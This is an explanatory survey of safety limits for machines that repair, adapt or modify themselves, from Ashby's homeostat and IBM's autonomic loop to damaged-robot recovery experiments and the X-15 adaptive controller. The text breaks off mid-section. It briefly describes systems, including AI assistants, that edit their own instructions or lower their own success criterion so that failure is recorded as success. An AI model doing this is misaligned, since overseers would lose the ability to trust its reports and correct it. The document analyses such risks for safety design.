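# Safety boundaries for machines that repair and adapt themselves

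## What self-repair, self-adaptation and self-modification mean

Some machines can restore a function they have lost, find a new way to work after damage, or rewrite parts of their own software. Examples include server software that restarts a crashed program, robots that learn to walk on a broken leg, and AI assistants that edit their own instructions. These abilities are most useful where no technician is available. But a machine that changes how it works may end up working in a way that nobody has tested, which is a safety problem that ordinary machines do not have. A safety boundary is any limit meant to keep a machine from causing harm. For these machines, the boundary can restrict what the machine does or what it may change about itself, and the choice depends on the kind of change the machine is making.

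A delivery robot with six wheels that loses one against a kerb could respond in four ways. It could fit a spare with its own arm. It could drive on the remaining five, after moving the load off the empty corner and correcting the steering for drift. It could change how it searches for new ways to drive, for example by trying small variations on its old driving before anything more drastic. Or it could lower its standard for acceptable driving, so that dragging itself along at a tenth of its old speed counts as normal service.

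Fitting the spare wheel is self-repair, which means that the machine itself restores a function it has lost. If the new wheel matches the old one, the robot ends up as it was before the accident, with its software unchanged. *Dynamic Level Sets* (Fiske, 2026), a paper on the mathematics of computation, describes healing in this strict sense, in which part of a system detects a change and part of it restores the original system.

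Self-adaptation means that a machine changes its own behaviour or settings to keep working in changed conditions. A delivery robot that loses a wheel adapts by driving on the other five. It can also adapt when nothing is broken, for example by slowing down on ice. When something is broken, adaptation can also amount to repair. The robot on five wheels is still missing a wheel, but it can again deliver parcels, which is its function.

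Self-modification means that a machine changes the rules, code or parts that produce its behaviour, including those that govern later changes. Changing the search procedure is one example. Under Fiske's test, a system is self-modifiable if it can add, replace or delete its own rules, and damage need not trigger the change. By that test, the five-wheeled driving may also count if the robot stores and keeps a new driving rule. A single event can be self-repair, self-adaptation and self-modification at once, because the first term refers to a result, the second to a purpose and the third to the thing altered.

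A robot that lowers its own standard for success has also modified itself, but it remains as crippled as before. It has changed its evaluation criterion, the standard by which a machine judges whether a repair or change has worked, so its own records now show a success. An engineer could have legitimately allowed the same slow crawl by specifying in advance that the robot must reach full speed on six wheels but may crawl on five. A robot that crawls under that rule is applying its standard without altering it, though an observer could not tell it apart from the first robot by watching them move.

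### Ashby's essential variables

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, wanted to explain how a brain that works like a machine could learn to behave well. He needed a definition of "well" that did not depend on an experimenter's opinion, so in *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) based it on survival. Each species has a number of essential variables, which are closely tied to survival and so tightly linked that a marked change in one eventually changes the others. Shortening a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, but if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he will soon be dead. Ashby defines behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within physiological limits. His recurring example is a kitten that at first may walk almost into a fire, but later sits at the distance where its skin is neither too hot nor too cold.

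A thermostat does something similar for a water bath if someone has assembled it correctly. If one component is reversed, it keeps driving the temperature away from the target. Ashby wanted a machine that could get out of such a state on its own, and he described a working one, the homeostat.

The homeostat consists of four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit puts out a current proportional to how far its magnet has swung from the centre, and that current pushes the magnets of the other three units. Whether the magnets settle depends on the direction in which each current enters a unit and the fraction of it that gets through. Under good settings the magnets return to the centre after somebody pushes one aside, while under bad settings they swing away faster and faster. When a magnet deviates by about 45 degrees, a relay closes and a rotary switch starts stepping through its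 positions, each of which applies new settings. The values on the switches came from a published table of random numbers. Four switches with 25 positions each give 390,625 combinations, and the stepping stops only when the machine reaches one that brings the magnets back.

In one trial the operator reversed a connection by hand. The magnet's movement became unstable, and the switch stepped once to a new setting, which happened to work. After a second reversal, three settings failed before a fourth held. In another trial, a light glass fibre forced two of the magnets to move together, a complication nobody had thought of until after the machine was complete. The homeostat reached settings that were stable with the fibre in place but became unstable when the operator removed it.

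Ashby illustrated the practical difference with an aeroplane whose automatic pilot has been connected the wrong way round to the ailerons, the wing flaps that control roll. After a small disturbance, an ordinary autopilot would keep increasing the roll to the end. A homeostat would also increase the roll at first, but once the deviation grew large enough, its switches would start stepping through other settings and stop at the first one that brought the plane level. The appeal of this design is that the builder has to specify so little. Ashby estimated that an ordinary linear system of a thousand variables needs at least a thousand correct adjustments to be stable, while a system built on the homeostat's principle needs about six.

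The drawback is that the machine adapts by making errors, and on an aeroplane those errors happen in flight. The machine doesn't change its settings until the roll is already large, and the next setting may be as bad as the last. There is also no general guarantee that the search ends. *Design for a Brain* works with machines that have so many settings in reserve that running out is not a concern, but we can't assume this of any real machine.

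Lecture slides by Di Paolo (2006) present the principle as two feedback loops. One runs between the organism and its surroundings. The other, which does the repairing, runs from the essential variables to the settings that shape behaviour. The homeostat cannot repair or alter this second loop, so the 45-degree threshold, the relay and the list of values stay as the builder left them.

### The autonomic computing loop

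IBM took up self-repair half a century later, as a maintenance problem. In October 2001 the company said that complexity was the main obstacle to progress in computing, because programs ran to tens of millions of lines of code and skilled people could barely install and tune them any longer. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) describes IBM's remedy, computer systems that manage themselves once administrators have given them high-level objectives. The name comes from the autonomic nervous system, which governs heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention. One of the four abilities promised for these systems was "self-healing", which meant detecting, diagnosing and repairing local faults in software and hardware.

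The design pairs a managed element, such as a database or a printer, with an autonomic manager that controls it. The manager runs a loop of monitoring, analysis, planning and execution, all of which use a shared store of knowledge. Telford explained in *The Autonomic Computing Architecture* (2004) that monitoring collects details from the system and organizes them into situations, analysis determines whether a situation requires a change, planning creates or selects a plan for it, and execution carries out the plan.

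Telford's *Autonomic Computing in Action* (2004), another set of IBM slides, follows one fault through the full loop. The managed element is an application server, a program that runs a company's other programs. It emits an event for an unmet dependency, because the file that holds an application is missing. Monitoring matches the event to a known pattern, which IBM called a symptom. Analysis follows a decision tree from the symptom to a "treatable cause", which here is a wrong path setting that makes the server look for the file in the wrong place. Planning draws up two steps, to check the path and then to configure it, and execution sends those commands to the server. A policy in the knowledge store sets the goal of 99.5 per cent availability between eight in the morning and six in the evening.

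Every step uses something that a person supplied beforehand. Telford's slides list these inputs as the symptoms and their treatable causes, the measurements and controls that the server offers, and policies based on the customer's goals. Correcting the path would not help if somebody had deleted the file. Kephart and Chess planned for such cases by having the system alert a human programmer when no known patch fits the diagnosis.

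Their own example is more cautious still. An accounting system installs an upgrade of five software modules. Within minutes, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system immediately restores its function by going back to the old version. A diagnostic component then uses the log files and a map of which modules depend on which to infer which of the three caused the problem. It sends a report to a software developer, who fixes the defect.

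The two founding designs have different weaknesses. The homeostat has no information about causes, so it can cope with a glass fibre that nobody foresaw, but only through blind trials. IBM's loop goes directly to the likely cause, but only for faults on its list. In both designs, people decide what counts as health. Kephart and Chess warned that while such systems would greatly reduce human error in operation, they would also greatly magnify the consequences of any error people made in specifying the goals.

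### Koch's four regimes

Neither account gives a way to compare a machine that corrects a file path with a machine that rewrites its own repair procedure. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, offers one, in a philosophical paper on human and artificial cognition. It separates three kinds of thing inside a system. Rules constrain what the system does, and they need not be written instructions; the strength of a connection in a neural network counts. Mechanisms change rules. Criteria select or judge the changes. A single step of modification then has the form

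R(t+1) = M( R(t), N, W )

where R is the rule, M the mechanism that changes it, N the criterion and W the relevant state of the world. In the training of a neural network, the network's numerical weights are the rules, the optimizer (the program that adjusts the weights) is the mechanism, and the loss function (the measure of error that the optimizer reduces) is the criterion.

Koch then defines four regimes by the highest thing that a change reaches. The robot's four responses fall into them in order.

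| Regime | What changes | The robot that lost a wheel | An artificial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed | Nothing in the system's organization | It runs a stored routine that fits the spare | An automaton with a fixed table of responses |
| 2. Local | A low-level rule | It learns to drive on five wheels | Updates to a network's weights, if the optimizer counts as part of the system |
| 3. Structural | A control rule, or a mechanism that changes rules | It changes how it looks for new ways to drive | A search for a better network structure, if the search runs inside the system |
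| 4. Evaluative | The criterion | It counts a crawl as driving | None that is uncontroversial |

The homeostat belongs in the second regime because its settings change, but the relay that changes them and the threshold for rejecting them stay fixed. The corrected file path also belongs no higher than the second regime.

Koch classifies changes along two axes: their depth, and whether they are blind or reflexive. A change is reflexive when the system's representation of what it is changing, or of how, helps cause the change. The homeostat's changes are blind because nothing in it represents its own wiring. IBM's manager works from a description of the server and its known faults, so its changes are arguably reflexive. Yet both systems make changes of the same depth. A detailed self-model therefore does not show that a machine can change its own repair procedure, and a machine without a self-model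 might still be able to do so.

Behaviour alone often does not reveal the regime. A robot that drives well on five wheels may have learned one new way of driving, or it may have changed how it learns. Koch proposes a transfer test to tell these apart. A local change alters what the system has learned but leaves how it learns much the same, while a structural change alters how learning proceeds across several tasks. Testing the robot would mean removing another wheel, or putting it on sand, and comparing how it learns with how it learned before. The difference matters to whoever has to approve the robot, because tests of one way of driving give no assurance about a changed learning procedure that will produce other ways of driving.

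Koch reports no experiments and treats the fourth regime as a category to investigate, without claiming that any machine or person has clearly reached it. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI program that rewrites the code it uses to improve itself, relies on selection criteria from outside. The category is still useful, if only because a new criterion raises the question of which criterion could approve it.

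### Where the machine ends

Both ifs in the table concern the word "self". Koch calls a change self-modification when the system's own functioning produces it, which depends on where one draws the line around the system. For example, a language model, the kind of neural network behind a chatbot, does not alter its own weights in ordinary use. A training program alters them, so the change comes from outside if the system is the model alone. If the system includes both the model and its training program, the same change may count as self-modification. Discussions of self-improving AI could benefit from Koch's warning that widening the line changes the object under discussion and does not show that the original part has gained any new power over itself.

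Ashby described the same difficulty. When a mechanic with an artificial arm repairs an engine, the arm can count as part of the mechanic or as part of the machinery he is working on. The boundary is clear anatomically, but functionally it is partly a matter of choice. Ashby was also wary of crediting too much to the "self". According to Complexity Digest's *[Classics] Principles of the self-organizing system* (2022), he attributed the homeostat's novel behaviour to an upper level that reorganized a lower one at random, rather than to an innate urge to change.

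Where we draw the line around a system affects which safety claims are true of it. Suppose the delivery robot cannot fit a wheel but drives to a depot where another machine fits it. The fleet repairs itself, but the robot does not, and a limit programmed into the robot does not restrict the depot. Similarly, "This machine cannot change its own standards" may be true of a model but false of the automated process that retrains it every night. For an AI assistant, the system must also include the harness, meaning the instructions, memory, tools and permissions around the model, because an assistant that can edit its stored instructions can change its later behaviour without changing any weights. The parts of a system may also not stay separate. Kephart and Chess expected that the boundary between the autonomic manager and the thing it manages might eventually become merely conceptual or disappear.

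A related confusion is between what a machine can alter and what people can alter. An engineer may read and rewrite every weight in a model that has no access to any of them. Koch distinguishes the two kinds of access, and the idea of a fixed limit depends on that distinction. A fixed limit is one that the machine itself cannot alter, though people with the authority to do so still can, perhaps easily.

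### Four questions for any machine

Koch recommends asking of every architecture what changes, what makes the change and which criterion stays fixed during it. Four questions are enough when the concern is safety.

1. What counts as broken? For Ashby it was a variable outside its limits, for IBM a symptom on a list. A machine with a poor answer will leave real faults alone or "repair" things that work, and a machine that can revise the answer can make a fault vanish without touching it.

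2. What may the machine change? The range runs from a single setting, through the procedure that chooses settings, to the criterion that judges the result. It also matters how far each may move. A robot that may vary its speed between two tested values has far less freedom than one that may store any driving rule it comes upon, though both changes are local.

3. What harm can a bad repair do? Part of the answer is physical, since a runaway magnet on a bench hurts nobody and a rolling aeroplane may kill everyone aboard. The rest depends on depth. As Koch points out, a bad change to a local rule can impair one skill, whereas a bad change to the mechanism that revises rules can impair the capacity to detect or correct later mistakes.

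4. Which part stays out of the machine's reach? In the homeostat it was the threshold, the relay and the list of values. In IBM's accounting system the debugging stayed with a developer, and the goals with the people who wrote them. The question has no answer until someone has said where the machine ends, because a part that the robot cannot touch may be one that the depot replaces every week.

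## How damaged robots learn to work again, and what they risk

A walking robot can break in more ways than its designers could list, so a table of known faults like IBM's isn't enough, and blind trials like the homeostat's would take too long. In *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006), Bongard, Zykov and Lipson had a robot work from a model of its own body. Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, calls this method self-modelling, in which the robot revises the model after it loses a component. Once the model no longer includes a lost leg, the robot can look for a way to walk on the legs it still has, even if nobody planned for that loss. The method's weakness is that the model can be wrong. If it mistakenly omits the left leg, the robot will plan a gait for a body without that leg.

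Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) dropped the diagnosis altogether in *Robots that can adapt like animals*. Their method, Intelligent Trial and Error, lets a damaged robot find out which gaits still work. An injured animal similarly tries different limps until it finds one that hurts less, without needing to know what is wrong with its leg.

### A map of 13,000 gaits

The robot in the main experiment had six legs and 18 motors. Its gait depended on 36 numbers, which set how far each joint swung, when, and for how long. Searching for a good combination on a damaged robot could take hours, so the researchers did most of the search in simulation before any damage occurred.

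A program sorted a six-legged robot's gaits by the share of time each leg spends on the ground. Each leg's share could take one of five values, which gave 15,625 categories. The program simulated a random gait on the intact robot, recorded its speed, and stored it in the matching category unless a faster gait was already there. It then took a stored gait, varied it slightly, simulated the result, and repeated this for millions of gaits. The finished map held about 13,000 gaits, each the fastest the program had found in its category. This computation is needed only once per robot design.

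The rest happens on the damaged robot:

1. The robot notices that its performance has dropped. It estimates its own speed with a depth camera.
2. It picks a gait from the map, favouring gaits that should be fast but also giving some weight to gaits whose speed is still uncertain.
3. It walks with that gait for a few seconds and measures the speed.
4. It corrects its prediction for that gait and for similar gaits.
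5. It stops if the measured speed is more than 90 per cent of the best speed it now predicts for any gait in the map. Otherwise it picks another gait.

The correction of similar gaits is what makes the method quick. After a single test, it amounts to

new prediction = old prediction + similarity × (measured speed − predicted speed)

where similarity is close to 1 for the tested gait and falls towards 0 for gaits that use the legs differently. Suppose the map promised 0.30 metres per second and the robot manages only 0.05. A related gait with a similarity of 0.8 and a prediction of 0.29 then drops to 0.09. One bad trial can discredit a whole family of gaits that lean on the broken leg.

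Under the stopping rule, the robot accepts lower speeds as its predictions fall. If the best prediction left in the map is 0.23 metres per second, the robot accepts anything above about 0.21. The robot has not changed the 90 per cent rule that the researchers wrote, but the rule sets no minimum speed, so a robot with enough damage would accept a very low one. Anyone who needs the robot to reach a certain speed has to add that requirement.

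Cully and colleagues tested the physical robot 40 times in each of six conditions and compared the gaits it found to a standard hand-designed gait.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait found by the robot, median (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
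| Makeshift repair to the tip of one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The robot recovered about two thirds of its best speed from before the damage when it was missing a leg. Across the four kinds of serious damage, the median recovery took 8 trials and 66 seconds. The 95th percentiles were 16 trials and 134 seconds, so at least one run in twenty took longer than the two minutes stated in the paper's abstract.

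The researchers also tested a physical eight-jointed arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. They damaged it in 14 ways, for example by jamming a joint at 45 degrees, giving one a permanent 45-degree error, or combining a broken joint with a misaligned one. The arm usually got within five centimetres of the bin's centre in under 30 seconds and fewer than ten trials. It corrected its aim by measuring its distance from the target, whereas factory arms normally rely on recalibration.

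The map makes this possible. When Cully and colleagues ran the same kind of search directly on the 36 numbers, it found no working gait. The method also assumes that behaviours that don't use the damaged part will work much as they did before. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016) call this the transferability hypothesis in *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*. It often holds for machines that can do the same job in many ways, such as a robot with six legs. When the hypothesis fails, the map is a poor guide, and the robot cannot search outside the map for a better gait.

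### Why the search is dangerous

Each trial is a movement that nobody has tested on the damaged body. Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016) warned in *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors* that Intelligent Trial and Error is likely to damage a robot further, because it searches only for performance and often tries behaviours too extreme for the hardware. They had in mind machines like the iCub, a fragile humanoid research robot that costs around 250,000 euros.

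Simulations of the intact robot can't reliably rule out dangerous gaits, because damage changes which gaits are dangerous. A crawl that puts weight on the left arm could be gentle while the arm works but slam the robot into the floor once the shoulder has locked. Some other methods for learning safely start from settings known to be safe, which are hard to provide when nobody knows what has broken.

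Papaspyros and colleagues added a limit on behaviour to the search and tested it on a simulated iCub that had to crawl as fast as possible. A trial counted as unsafe if the sum of the forces at the robot's contact points exceeded a set threshold. They did 20 runs of 30 trials each on each of four maps.

Without the limit, the median number of unsafe trials was about 29 out of 30, whatever the damage. Most of the gaits the robot finally chose were also unsafe. Making low force a second goal alongside speed still left the median above 22. With the limit, the median fell below 10 for a locked shoulder and for a locked hip, but was 14 for a locked shoulder with a bent elbow. Oddly, it was below 10 when the robot had a locked hip in addition to that shoulder and elbow damage.

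The constrained search also found faster safe gaits than both alternatives, though the difference was not statistically significant for the locked shoulder with a bent elbow.

These numbers are counts of limits broken in a simulator, so we can't infer from them how many trials would have harmed a real iCub. The researchers also ran all 30 trials every time, while the damaged six-legged robot typically stopped after eight. But stopping early does little for safety if nearly every trial is unsafe from the start.

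### How the limit enters the search

The constrained search gives each candidate gait a score:

score = expected improvement × probability of staying within the limit

Expected improvement is how much faster a gait should be than the best one so far, averaged over the speeds the robot predicts are possible, with slower outcomes counting as zero. If there are several limits, such as one on force and one on tilt, the robot multiplies the expected improvement by the probability of staying within each limit. It tries the gait with the highest score and then updates its predictions of speed and force.

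A damaged robot might have two crawling gaits to choose from. Gait A is predicted to increase its speed by 0.10 metres per second, but has only a 20 per cent chance of staying within the force limit. Gait B is predicted to increase its speed by 0.04 metres per second and has a 90 per cent chance of staying within the limit.

- Gait A: 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.020
- Gait B: 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036

The robot tries gait B, although an unconstrained search would have chosen gait A. If B's expected improvement were only 0.02, its score would be 0.018, and the robot would try gait A despite an 80 per cent chance of breaking the limit. The formula lowers the score of a dangerous trial but never rules it out, since a large enough expected gain in speed can always outweigh the danger. The probabilities are also estimates that come mostly from simulations of an undamaged robot early on, and the robot learns where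 the limit lies partly by breaking it.

So the limit reduces the number of unsafe trials but does not prevent them all. That would require a safeguard outside the search, such as a separate component that shuts off the motors when the force gets too high.

Papaspyros and colleagues, not the robot, set the threshold after preliminary experiments on how contact forces relate to the robot's behaviour at high crawling speeds. If they had set it too high, the search would have counted harmful gaits as safe, and nothing in the method would have revealed the mistake.

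### Recovery without resets

Most robot learning methods depend on someone returning the robot to its starting point after a failed trial. That is possible in a laboratory, but in a collapsed building each trial begins wherever the last one ended. A robot facing a wall, for example, should not test whether it can still walk forwards.

Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues built Reset-free Trial-and-Error for this situation. The robot still starts with a map from simulation, but here the map lists where each movement takes it. After damage, the robot learns how far each movement now leaves it from where the map predicts. Before each step, it simulates many possible sequences of movements, allows for its own uncertainty, and carries out the first movement of the best sequence. The designers chose how heavily to penalize collisions, giving 100 points for reaching a target and deducting 1,000 for hitting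 an obstacle.

Researchers removed the middle right leg of a real six-legged robot and sent the robot to a series of targets about 2.8 metres apart. In one arena it needed a median of 13 three-second movements per target, compared with 28 for a robot that planned in the same way but didn't learn. In a second arena the figures were 18 and 25. No one touched the robot, but unlike a robot in a collapsed building, it had a motion-capture system that supplied its exact position, and it knew beforehand where the obstacles were. The researchers tested other kinds of damage, including a shortened leg combined with a missing one, only in simulation, where the robot regained between 52 and 80 per cent of its original ability, depending on the damage and the terrain.

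Kim's work, from October 2026, addresses another weakness, which is that a gait that looks good for a second may fail over the next ten. Before the real robot is damaged, Kim's program repeatedly simulates each candidate gait on damaged bodies and records how the gait's quality changes. After the damage, the robot runs short tests and walks between them with the best gait found so far.

Kim's method also differs in subtracting a penalty for uncertainty when it scores a gait. The comparison method, modelled on Intelligent Trial and Error, adds a bonus instead, because an uncertain gait might turn out to be excellent. Suppose one gait has a predicted quality of 0.50 with an uncertainty of 0.20, and another has 0.45 with an uncertainty of 0.02. The comparison method adds 1.5 times the uncertainty, which gives 0.80 and 0.48, so it selects the first gait. After its first trial, Kim's method subtracts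 0.35 times the uncertainty, which gives 0.43 and 0.44, so it selects the second. The results got worse when Kim removed the penalty, which suggests that caution can help a robot recover as well as protect it, although Kim claims no formal guarantee of safety.

All of this took place in simulation, across 108 tasks in which a six-legged robot lost a leg, lost the lower part of a leg, or had a leg's joints locked. On a scale where 1 means as good as the intact robot, the final gait scored on average 0.106 higher than with the comparison method and 0.086 higher than with no adaptation. Scores remained low when the robot had lost all or part of a leg. When a leg's joints were locked, the old gait still worked fairly well. Searching for a new one produced a better final gait, but the robot probably performed slightly worse during the search, so a robot that can still get home on its old gait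 may do best to keep it.

Each trial takes time and carries risk, so it would help to know how many trials a map made beforehand saves. *Nine Trials to Recover* (2026), a benchmark for soft robots also from October, is meant to provide a baseline. The robot gets no map of gaits for damaged bodies and only nine complete trials. Failed trials stay in the record, and each body's score is the worse of its results under two kinds of damage, so a lucky choice of damage can't inflate the score. A designer who adds a map or a safety layer can check whether the addition improves on the plain search.

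### Recognizing the damage instead

A robot that knew what had happened to it could skip the search and avoid most of the danger. Two studies from 2026 return to diagnosis for this or a similar reason. In *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments*, Stewart-Height, Jahagirdar and Matni (2026) trained a detector that uses a four-legged robot's internal sensors to recognize a single failed limb, so that the controller can choose the right three-legged gait. This is close to IBM's loop, with a learned detector in place of the table of symptoms, and someone must still prepare a gait for each failure in advance.

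In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) trained one controller on many variations of a robot's body. A second module uses the robot's recent movements to estimate, within half a second, which variation it now has. On a real Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog, the system kept walking steadily with one leg fully locked and with a five-kilogram load, while controllers that didn't adapt failed.

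Recognition took half a second, compared with the minute that the six-legged robot spent stumbling about. But Li and colleagues demonstrated it only for changes in load and joint range, and they leave broader kinds of damage to future work. The choice between the two approaches depends largely on how well the designers can foresee the damage. Recognition is faster and probably gentler when the damage resembles what the robot was trained on. A search can handle damage that nobody foresaw, but the robot has to make mistakes along the way.

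### Robots that replace their parts

The robots described so far stay broken and learn to work despite the damage. Modular robots, which consist of many similar units, could in principle discard a broken part and attach a new one.

In *Robot Metabolism* (2024; journal version 2025), Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues built robotic bars that are 28 centimetres long, can stretch to 43 and have a magnet at each end. Six bars make a pyramid with a triangular base, and a seventh can serve as its walking stick. In one physical experiment, the walking stick was "dead". The pyramid attached itself to a fresh bar, the "dead" one contracted, let go and rolled away down the slope, and the pyramid toppled over twice to get into position. It lifted the new bar off the ground after about three minutes and eventually walked on with it.

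That is self-repair of the body, but a person at a keyboard steered the bars in every physical experiment, sometimes by starting a prepared sequence of movements. When the researchers let structures crawl off a 30-centimetre ledge to break them apart, only some came back together, even with an operator. In several attempts, the bars flew down the ramp or rolled out of reach. In simulation, the team let the bars move at random in 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each. A flat shape of six bars formed in 44 per cent of the runs, but the pyramid never did. Wyder and colleagues argue that it would have formed with more runs, and that the bars could therefore grow without guidance. They may be right, but this shows only that such growth is possible and gives little evidence of how often it would happen.

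The walking stick made the pyramid over 66 per cent faster on a ten-degree slope, which also matters for safety. When a machine picks up parts, the tests its makers ran on the smaller version may no longer cover what it can do, even if its software hasn't changed.

In March 2026 a team at Northwestern University published work on a modular robot that can run outdoors. Each module is a jointed leg with its own motor, battery and computer. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) explains how the robot copes with losing modules. The team first trained four controllers in simulation, one each for a four-legged robot that was intact, missing one leg, missing both hind legs, or reduced to a single module. They then trained one controller to imitate all four. It receives no information about which modules are still attached, so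 it has to infer this from how the body responds to its commands.

The researchers tested this controller on the physical robot after three amputations that were not in its training. They removed one hind leg, then both, and finally everything but one module. Each time the robot moved further forward than with its original controller. They tested many other kinds of damage only in simulation, including dead modules that stay attached as useless weight.

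Northwestern University's press statement *These robots are born to run — and never die* (2026) says that a lost leg can roll home and rejoin its team. Rolling home is plausible because a single module can roll, but a person has to reattach the leg with nuts and bolts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their robots cannot yet absorb modules or repair themselves. The modules were also less independent in the experiments than their hardware allows, because a remote computer calculated their movements and sent the commands over Wi-Fi.

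Because the controller doesn't detect which modules have come off, it keeps sending them commands. A severed leg, which is 62 centimetres long when extended and has its own battery, can therefore keep moving after the rest of the robot has walked away. An emergency stop that halts only the main body would leave the leg running.

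## What makes a safety boundary meaningful

If a leg detaches from a modular robot and keeps running on its own, an emergency stop that halts only the main body no longer serves its purpose, even though nobody has altered the stop and no part of it has failed. So a boundary on a machine that changes needs more than a sensible numerical limit.

The sentence "A delivery robot must not drive faster than 1.5 metres per second on a pavement" could describe a preference, a habit, a written instruction or a limit.

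The statement that a robot stays below a certain speed describes a preference if the robot weighs speed against its other goals. The planner that Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues built for damaged robots treats collisions this way. The penalty for one collision equals the reward for ten targets, so a plan that reaches eleven targets with one collision scores higher than standing still. The statement describes a habit if the robot just never goes faster, perhaps because its wheels slip at higher speeds. That habit ends when the robot fits better wheels. A written instruction works only if the machine reads it, interprets it correctly and follows it, and it offers even less protection if the machine may edit it.

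A speed limit requires something that stops the robot from driving faster, regardless of its plans, its wheels or how it interprets the rules. A research report by VTT, the Finnish technical research centre, likewise describes safety constraints as things that somebody must enforce. Preferences and instructions can still prevent a good deal of harm, but it would be a mistake to rely on them as limits.

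### Five tests

Chambers (2017), in *A General Theory of Love*, asked a mailing list for safety engineers how anyone could set boundaries on a machine that changes its behaviour after it leaves the development shop. He had suggested that the concept of boundaries was becoming less useful. Peter Ladkin, a safety researcher at Bielefeld, called this nonsense and listed accidents in which engineers had drawn the line between a system and its surroundings in the wrong place. These accidents show why boundaries matter, but not how to set them for a machine whose behaviour keeps changing.

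Five tests help show whether a safety boundary is meaningful, though no standard lists them together. The test for independence comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with safety functions carried out by electronics and software. The test about harms rests on definitions by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. The other three tests, and the grouping of all five, are a synthesis of lessons from accidents and experiments on damaged robots.

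**The adapting part cannot alter the limit.** A delivery robot meets this condition if a separate circuit cuts motor power above 1.5 metres per second and the driving software has no connection that could change that limit. It does not meet it if the limit is stored in a settings file that the repair routine can overwrite. Functional-safety practice, whose general standard is IEC 61508, uses a wider sense of independence, in which no single fault can disable both the ordinary control and the safeguard. If the circuit takes its speed reading from the same sensor as the driving software, the software still cannot alter the circuit, but a sensor failure would disable both. Such shared dependencies are easy to miss. Ladkin mentions people who claimed that their systems did not depend on GPS, until nearby jamming disabled them.

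**The limit still refers to the right thing after the machine has changed.** Suppose the circuit counts wheel turns and allows two per second. With wheels 75 centimetres around, that is 1.5 metres per second. If the robot repairs itself with wheels one metre around, the unchanged circuit allows 2 metres per second. A sensor that measures speed over the ground would meet this condition because its reading doesn't depend on wheel size. Ladkin's example of a failure is Ariane 501, the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket. A subsystem received sensor values that were correct for the rocket's path but outside the range it treated as normal. That range had suited the older Ariane 4.

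**A breach can be detected in time.** The time to notice a breach plus the time to act must be shorter than the time until harm occurs. Suppose a robot must stop for anyone within a metre, and braking from full speed takes 0.4 seconds and 30 centimetres. If it checks for people ten times a second, it travels at most 15 centimetres before noticing someone, so it stops within 45 centimetres. If it checks once a second, it may travel 1.5 metres before noticing and hit the person.

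A fast check doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an indicator meant to show whether a relief valve was open instead showed the state of an electrical part in the circuit that operated the valve. Some designs intervene before a breach. Barrier functions correct a command as the machine approaches a limit, and backup controllers take over from the main one.

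**A meaningful safety boundary needs a safe fallback state.** A delivery robot on a wide pavement can safely stop and lose power, but on a level crossing it needs enough power and control left to clear the rails. An aeroplane cannot stop in flight, so its fallback must be another way of flying.

**The limit covers the harms that matter.** *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) defines an accident, as Leveson's method uses the term, as an undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss, such as injury, property damage, pollution or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to an accident if the surroundings are bad enough. Leveson's textbook *Engineering a Safer World* therefore starts with unacceptable losses, then moves to the system's boundaries and hazards, and only then to the constraints. People have to decide which losses count, and Ladkin notes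 that Leveson treats this as a stipulation, since systems science does not settle it.

The force limit that Papaspyros and colleagues put on their simulated crawling robot is a meaningful safety boundary if the only concern is breaking the robot. It would not be enough in a room with people, because a robot can block a fire exit or knock over a kettle without much force at its contact points.

Leveson's method, STPA, is a way to search for hazards that a list of broken parts would miss. In the version taught in *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020), the analyst considers four ways each command could cause a hazard. The delivery robot, for example, might fail to brake when a child steps out, brake on a level crossing, brake too late, or release the brake too soon on a slope. The analyst turns each of these into a constraint, such as "the controller shall not apply the brake on a crossing". For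 a machine that adapts, the analyst has to examine the adapting part in the same way, because installing a new driving rule may be harmless at the depot but dangerous halfway across a road.

### The loss of the X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aeroplane, launched from a B-52 bomber, that could fly at six times the speed of sound and climb above 100 kilometres. Only one of the three built, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96. It broke up on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only aerospace flight accident to kill crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

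The MH-96 controller was meant to make the aeroplane respond to the stick in the same way everywhere. This was difficult because the tail surfaces have almost no effect in the thin air at the top of a flight and a strong effect lower down. The controller compared how fast the aeroplane was rotating with how fast the pilot wanted it to rotate, and moved the surfaces in proportion to the difference, by a factor called the gain. At a gain of 0.5, a difference of 10 degrees per second moves the surfaces by 5 degrees. If the gain is too low, the aeroplane is sluggish, and if it is too high, every correction overshoots and the aeroplane starts to oscillate.

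The MH-96 found its gain without measuring the air. As NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains, it raised the gain until the system began to oscillate on the verge of instability, and then kept that oscillation small. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstruct the rule as a subtraction:

excess = size of the oscillation in a watched frequency band − fixed threshold

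When the excess is positive, the gain goes down. When it is negative, the gain goes up.

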